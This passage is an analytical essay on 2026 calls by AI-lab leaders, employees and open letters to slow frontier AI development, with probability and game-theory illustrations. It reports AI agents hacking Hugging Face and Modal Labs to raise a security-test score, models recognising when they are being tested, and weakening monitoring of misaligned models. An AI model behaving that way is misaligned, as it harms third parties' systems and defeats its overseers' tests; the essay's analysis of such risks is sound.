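0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2%. If monitoring catches only half of the misaligned models, the chance is 11%. The figures are invented and the models themselves are no worse in the second case, but the company should be more than four times as worried about the ones it approves.

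Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI. He partly accepted this argument but did not think it excused recklessness.

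Safety researchers would recognise nearly all of this. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever predicted that AI would become too smart for people to judge, and Pachocki describes one way this may be starting to happen. Pachocki's account also weakens the optimists' case from 2019, because developers may not notice faults in models that show less of their reasoning.

The essay is less convincing as a plan. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't say speeding up is the right choice for researchers collectively. Every laboratory can reason this way, and if they all do, they all speed up. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed", but doesn't say which test result would make that necessary. He wants to build an automated AI researcher to help with alignment, which raises the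 same circular problem as I. J. Good's docile machine.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own appeal on 12 September, after a week in which Anthropic employees had warned that AI's current course could lead to human extinction (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning is unusually precise for a chief executive, and by September 2027 people should be able to judge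 whether AI has become that capable.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier laboratory would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

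Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The other two steps are requests, since no company can carry them out alone. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence doesn't slow development. Puel considers Anthropic's commitment the first by a laboratory to act without waiting for others, but calls the measures modest.

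In September Amodei still rejected a halt and worried about authoritarian states. But an accident had changed his mind about slowing down. He now thought that democracies could start without a global agreement, and that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. His critics had told him in January that a frightening accident might make governments more willing to cooperate.

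Amodei did not think he should have supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment during a pause would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought models had since become worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Shane Legg made a similar argument in 2011.

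The argument holds for laboratory research but not for politics. Amodei's comparison with Treebeard implies that governments need years of warning. A pause in 2023 would have given them some, though they might not have used it.

Safety researchers had already suggested something closer to a limit. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company estimate how fast it could safely improve its AI and commit not to go faster. The company could make an exception if keeping the commitment would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Most laboratories think they are more careful than their rivals, so how much the commitment limits them depends largely on who decides whether a competitor has been shown to be less cautious.

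### The executives who agreed and those who refused

Altman and Musk supported Amodei's essay the day it came out. Altman's support was consistent with his 2023 essay, in which he foresaw limits on computing power. Musk had said in July that he saw no way of halting AI, but he could believe that and still want it to develop more slowly. Their support is weak evidence of what they would do, because neither gave anything up by expressing it.

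Zuckerberg disagreed three days later. He said that competition and legal liability already gave companies enough reason to act on their own (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). He explained, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He thought it was up to each company to make its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Jensen Huang went further, saying AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

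Zuckerberg is partly right about customers. They will quickly drop an agent that ignores instructions, so the market rewards what Pachocki calls goal alignment. But customers are much less able to predict how an agent will behave in a new situation, and they have less reason to care when it does its job by breaking into someone else's computers.

Legal liability is meant to cover harm to other people, but it works poorly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

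0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion,

but a court can't take more than the company has, so the expected cost to its owners is at most

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

An AI company that considers only money will spend no more than $10 billion to remove a $200 billion risk. It will spend no more to prevent human extinction than to prevent its own bankruptcy, since nobody would be left to sue. Amodei later wrote that liability should remain in force but could not ensure safety by itself.

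By 26 September Zuckerberg was saying that companies could pause development over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He again argued that customer demand would make companies ensure safety. But a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that continue. This risk is the main reason other executives wanted to slow down together.

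Each man's position also suited his business. Huang sells the chips that companies need to go faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a slower race can help whoever is in front. Karpf still agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

### Whether the proposals are too weak

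Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, did not want the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that power can only publicize a problem and hope that embarrassment makes the company fix it. Karpf also noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

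Some academics doubted there was much to slow down. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. In the same article, Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern and expected AI simply to keep progressing. Anthropic planned to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Hype might explain why a company warns about its own technology, but it is a weaker explanation for why a company lets outsiders in to report what goes wrong.

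On 29 September, the White House gave the companies an agreement that was easier to accept. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) adds that the audits would be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering making the accord binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, spoke at the 29 September event and stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. He could do so without changing his mind, because audits don't require anyone to slow down.

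### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, that the White House accord encouraged similar steps at other companies, and that the US government had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wanted a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally.

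His limit on recursive self-improvement would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. This is a bigger sacrifice than giving a warning, because a company that follows it goes two weeks without using its best model to help with research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period and estimates how much time it would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has its own proposals for pacing it. The estimates come from the project's model, and Lifland stresses that those for the 60–90 day wait are very uncertain.

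| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

On this model, delaying one pretraining run (the long first stage of training an AI system) by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. The company loses little because its other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period applies to each new AI system and slows the research that leads to the next.

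Even the longest delay in the table is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The delays would provide between about 15% of that time (three and a half months out of two years) and about 40% (five months out of one year). The rest would have to come from his other proposals. One would let the government block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. That goes further than the aircraft-style testing he proposed in June.

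Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects constant disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure such risks well. Pachocki's safety standards have the same problem, since they depend on monitoring that he says is becoming less reliable. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without deciding whether a model is trustworthy, although a cap would also slow research that turned out to be safe.

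Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised the thinking behind the proposals. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that Anthropic can draw other companies into a "race to the top" on safety. He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked this method but considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and pointed out that a leading company also makes its competitors develop AI faster. Amodei conceded that being ahead speeds up the field. He still thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

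The dispute about China depends largely on how long alignment will take. Amodei still wants to protect the American lead with chip controls and to slow development while staying ahead. If alignment needs only a year or two, a large enough lead could provide that time. Lifland expects it to need many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

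## Open letters and joint statements

Amodei has written his own appeals for slower development, but he has also signed texts that other people wrote. In 2023 he and his main rivals signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2026 he joined more than a thousand laboratory employees who wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, and in November a similar number of people signed a statement against his company. Signatories usually have to accept the whole text or not sign, so they can't add conditions as they could in their own essays. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone was willing to support a text in public, but much weaker evidence of what they think about each claim in it.

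### How organisers write a text that many people will sign

Each claim that organisers add gives somebody a reason to refuse. Suppose 90% of the people they want would accept any given claim, and objections to different claims are unrelated. The share who would accept all of *n* claims is then

0.9ⁿ,

which is 90% for one claim, 59% for five and 35% for ten. In practice the same people tend to object to several claims, so organisers lose fewer names than this. But anyone who wants a long list of eminent signatories still has a strong reason to write very little.

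People sign open letters and joint statements partly to find out, and to show, that others share their concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement about extinction risk published in 2023, says in its preamble that experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that everyone would know it and know that everyone else did too. If each of ten worried researchers will speak out only after three others have, none of them will speak. An organiser can prevent this by collecting their names privately and publishing them together, so that nobody has to go first.

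Stuart Russell said in 2015 that senior researchers were privately worried, and a joint statement is a good way to make such concerns public. But someone who signs with 350 colleagues risks much less than someone who gives the same warning alone, so signing is weaker evidence of how strongly they feel.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories wanted more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They called the potential benefits huge and mentioned pitfalls, but did not say that AI might kill everyone. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun.

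Few researchers had a reason to refuse to sign, because even those who think an AI takeover is fantasy have no use for a machine that does what nobody wants. Within days, Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research. The donation is better evidence of his concern than his signature, although it was a small expense for him.

Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. Participants voted on draft principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% supported. Several of these dealt with very advanced systems. Under these, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, put strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Participants could not agree on how capable AI might become, so they adopted a principle against making strong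 assumptions about its upper limits.

Each principle had 90% support, but the share who accepted the whole list could have been much smaller. If objections were unrelated, only 0.9²³, or about 9%, would have agreed with all 23. The true share was surely higher, but readers can't tell from an endorsement which principles a person cared about and which they merely put up with.

Leaders of AI laboratories, including Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, agreed to the principles, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but this did not oblige any company to follow them.

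### The pause letter

In the institute's much more demanding letter of March 2023, the signatories called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not quickly agree. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Musk and a few DeepMind researchers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

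People had very different reasons for not signing the March letter. LeCun disagreed with its premise. Altman thought caution was important but said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought the proposed pause was far too little. Geoffrey Hinton was worried about AI but did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked at Google. He resigned a few weeks later.

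The list of signatories was unreliable at first. It included LeCun, who had not signed, and the institute had to stop displaying new names while it checked them. For the extinction statement two months later, the organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Many respondents did not expect a six-month pause to happen, or doubted that it would achieve much. Relatively few were mainly afraid that AI would soon threaten humanity's survival, and a common worry was how fast companies were competing. The students heard only from those who chose to answer, so the proportions may not hold for all 30,000 signatories.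 Still, the replies show that some signatories wanted to draw attention to a problem and did not expect a pause.

Musk's signature is even harder to interpret, because he had registered his own AI company that same month. No frontier laboratory adopted the pause, and companies later built systems far more powerful than GPT-4.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, Bengio, and Hinton, who had left Google by then. LeCun again did not sign.

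The one-sentence May statement is more frightening than the pause letter's central request, but far easier for a laboratory leader to accept. The pause letter specified who should stop doing what, when to start and for how long at least. A chief executive who signed it in March would have had to stop training larger models in April or explain why not. The May statement doesn't specify who should make preventing extinction a priority or what anyone should do about it. A leader could sign it while sincerely believing that the best way to reduce the risk was for a careful company to build the technology first.

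It also says nothing about how likely extinction is. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could sign, because with 8 billion people alive the expected number of deaths would be

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million,

which is plenty to justify a global priority. Someone at 90% could sign too. A signatory might therefore be almost certain that AI will turn out well, as long as they don't think the danger is negligible.

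The blog post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* called the statement self-serving and accused Altman of rejecting rules that he and his peers had not helped to write. It also noted that Musk hadn't signed and that the organisers had singled out Meta for staying away. Self-interest plausibly motivated some company leaders, but it doesn't explain the whole list of signatories well. Hinton had just given up his job, and Meta stayed away even though it had as much to gain as its rivals from making its technology sound powerful. The organisers expected the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and said in their press release that governments should deal with both.

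The statement created the common knowledge its organisers wanted. After May 2023 nobody could reasonably say that only outsiders worried about extinction from AI, since the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a warning about it. The statement did not specify what those three would be willing to give up to reduce that risk.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 800 people had signed when the statement was released, and over 100,000 signed later. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and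 Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one.

The pause letter set a minimum length for the pause, while this prohibition had two conditions for ending it but no test for whether either had been met. Supporters could sign with different ideas of what "broad consensus" means. If nearly every expert has to agree, people like Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The ban might be short if a modest majority is enough.

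*Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many safety researchers write, treated this breadth as an advantage. Someone could sign and keep trying to make superintelligence safely, or sign and work to stop anyone building it unsafely. Signatories could add up to 600 characters explaining their position, which partly solves the problem of having to accept the whole text.

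The post also urged laboratory staff who agreed with the statement to sign for the sake of colleagues who already had, because each extra name protects them. A company can more easily punish one employee than fifty. This is a decent reason to sign, but fifty names from one laboratory may then reflect loyalty to colleagues as well as fifty separate judgments about the risk. The laboratories, meanwhile, kept working towards superintelligence.

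### The employees' letter of July 2026

When OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, it revealed that its agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own model training, and Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

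A week later, employees of frontier laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people signed on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. By early August, 1,324 had signed. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

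The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but were not yet asking for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise separates preparing to slow down from slowing down now. This distinction explains how Amodei could sign. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because nobody had a way to enforce one, and the signatories asked governments to help find a way.

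The signatories were worried about competitive pressure, which Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. In that situation, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would prefer to slow down together. Suppose two companies each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then gains a company one extra point whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Employees can all sign a letter saying they would prefer both companies to slow down, but this doesn't change either company's incentives. A penalty of more than one point for racing would change them, but only if someone could detect the racing and impose the penalty. This is a good argument for asking for tools and government help instead of promises.

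Of the first 1,134 signatories, almost half worked at Anthropic and 267 withheld their names. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count of what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and presumably include people in sales and other non-research jobs. Some of Google's signatories may work outside DeepMind, which would make DeepMind's share too high.

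Even exact figures wouldn't show how many employees agreed with the letter, because people who agree may not sign. Anthropic's 9.8% could mean that half its staff agreed and about a fifth of those signed, or that everyone agreed and about a tenth signed. Its rate was about five times Google's, possibly because its employees were more concerned. But they could also see their own chief executive's name on the list, so they had little reason to fear that signing would displease him.

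Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people, and points out that much more than 4% of the best-known names signed. The letter is therefore better evidence about prominent researchers than about ordinary staff. He also noted that xAI, Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

*We Must Act Now*, published on 13 July 2026, also warned of rapid change, but its more than 200 signatories, many of them economists, were concerned with economic upheaval that could exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). Someone who expects AI to make the world far richer could still sign it.

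In the other, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. They were asking their own employers to turn down a powerful customer, so they probably took a larger personal risk than the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who made their request to the government alongside several of their bosses.

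Pachocki and Amodei both went further in September and asked for development to slow. The letter may have encouraged them by showing that employees of rival companies would support a slowdown, but the break-in at Hugging Face gave them a separate reason.

### *The MisAnthropic Statement*

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement Amodei had signed in 2023, helped with a joint statement against his company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that a few could use it to gain too much power. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules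 that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

The center gave more detail in its announcement, summarised in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. It also said that in February the company had removed its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need as they become more capable. It further accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. This last charge is the hardest to judge from a single example. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

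More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal. Safety researchers such as Nate Soares signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, the founder of "effective accelerationism", a movement to build AI as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center. He said they all saw the danger in a company that convinces itself its own dominance is for the greater good.

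People with opposing views on AI risk could sign the same text because it reports that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI without saying that the warning is correct. A safety researcher can read the sentence as accusing the company of recklessness for building something it knows to be dangerous, while an accelerationist can read it as accusing the company of hypocrisy for frightening people about a technology it is eager to sell. The signatories include Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.99%, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who in September had seen no cause for concern in talk of recursive self-improvement.

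Other phrases gave other groups a reason to sign. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that anyone can download. People in that part of the industry often suspect large laboratories of seeking rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, which the letter calls "self-serving regulation". Anthropic had called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's), though Willison quotes the company denying that it had ever advocated banning downloadable models. Critics of corporate power could sign because of the final line. Some signatories also had business reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

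A list like this is poor evidence about whether AI will turn out well, because its members would give nearly every possible answer. It is better evidence that distrust of Anthropic had spread well beyond people who fear extinction. Even so, the coalition was at least partly organized. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had "joined" it. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, that the center had led the statement.

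Soares explained his own objection the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). He wrote that the leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance of destroying humanity and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. He was unsure whether this could ever justify building superintelligence, but he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that treats human extinction from AI as a real risk. Soares complained that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

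The share sale went ahead despite the statement and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ten days after the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's general approach in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The spokesperson repeated the company's "race to the top" argument and said that it had sought to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

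This defence compares Anthropic with its rivals, but the signatories say that Anthropic isn't safe, which could be true even if every other company were worse. Mowshowitz had made the same distinction in October, writing that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That can be true even of a relatively careful company if it is far enough ahead. For example, if Anthropic has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, it accounts for a 6% risk of catastrophe. A more careless rival with a 20% chance of being first and a 20% chance of then causing a catastrophe accounts for a 4% risk.

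## Resignations and warnings from laboratory staff

Researchers who resign in protest give up a salary, sometimes a large shareholding, and any influence over the work, whereas people who sign a mass open letter usually keep their jobs. Those who resign have also seen parts of the work that outsiders can't. Their accounts can show that something happens, but not how often, because only a handful of staff have resigned this publicly and they chose to speak.

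### Leike and Kokotajlo leave OpenAI

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in the same week in May 2024. They had led a team working on how to align superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

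Leike's complaint about computing power is unusually useful because OpenAI could have refuted it with figures. He gave up a senior post, but he joined Anthropic before the end of the month and continued similar research there. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what he thought of OpenAI than of how he expected AI to turn out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left a few weeks earlier because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once AGI was near. OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. When the terms became public in May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause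 and that it embarrassed him. The company then released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he had expected to lose them when he refused, which makes his refusal some of the best evidence of sincerity in the public record.

Some of the other people who left OpenAI before then may have stayed silent because they had no complaint, and others because they had signed the agreement. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements to suppress warnings about risk. Six of them withheld their names.

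Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he gave 2029 as his median forecast for AGI and said he expected the current path to have terrible consequences unless people got extremely lucky.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He was worried about AI, biological weapons and the state of the world more generally. He planned to study poetry, move back to Britain and "become invisible". NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, whose headline overstates his role, reports that he also cited conflicts with the organisation's values.

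Sharma gave up more than Leike in one respect, because he did not move to another laboratory. But he named no decision or practice he objected to, so Anthropic had little to rebut and outsiders had nothing to check. PC Gamer mocked his letter and quoted Michal Podlewski's joke that the AI safety resignation letter is "now a distinct literary genre". Readers who have seen several such letters may stop paying attention, though similar warnings from people at different companies should count for somewhat more than a single warning.

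### Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post with a time stamp of 12:04 a.m. on 9 September. If the stamp is in Universal Time, he posted at 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September, San Francisco time, which fits most news reports. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the post to Monday, a day too early.

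Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to build advanced AI first because they believed no rival would act responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

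Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, not fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not decide on their own to develop this kind of AI. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" therefore meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible, not that the companies had broken safety rules. A person can reach that conclusion without inside information, and Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what AI leaders believe.

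He told Axios that models know when people are testing them and think about it, and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Jakub Pachocki had written about this weakness in monitoring about two days before.

Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. Leaving then was expensive, because the company was heading for a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wanted would presumably have lowered their value. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined only in July, which would make his stay about ten weeks at most, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer put it at six weeks. In all three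 accounts, he left before his shares vested. His short stay is more a reason to doubt how well he knew Anthropic than to doubt his sincerity. He also worked on pretraining, not alignment.

According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently planned the publicity, as most people with a warning would.

Neither company responded at first. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment. On 13 September Dario Amodei said in a CNN interview that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. Paddo correctly objects that Amodei accepted Coxon's description of the danger but rejected the remedy, since Amodei had written in an essay published the day before that pacing does not mean halting. Paddo also complains that Amodei's agreement "changed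 nothing", which is too harsh because Anthropic promised in the same essay to let in outside evaluators.

### What Coxon's colleagues agreed with

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied "Jacob is correct here" within an hour and a half of Coxon's first post. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a solution was not clearly on track.

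News reports said that Hubinger had backed Coxon, which is only partly right. The post he quoted was the one about what AI developers believe, not the one that called the companies irresponsible. "Trying its best" sits awkwardly with that accusation, and Hubinger kept his job. The two men were also talking about different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" was a little over four years away, counting to the end of 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be

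1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044,

or about 4%. Hubinger said "greater than" 10%, and he may expect most of the danger to come early or late, so this is only a rough conversion. It does show that readers who combined the two posts into a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 had more than doubled the risk he might have had in mind.

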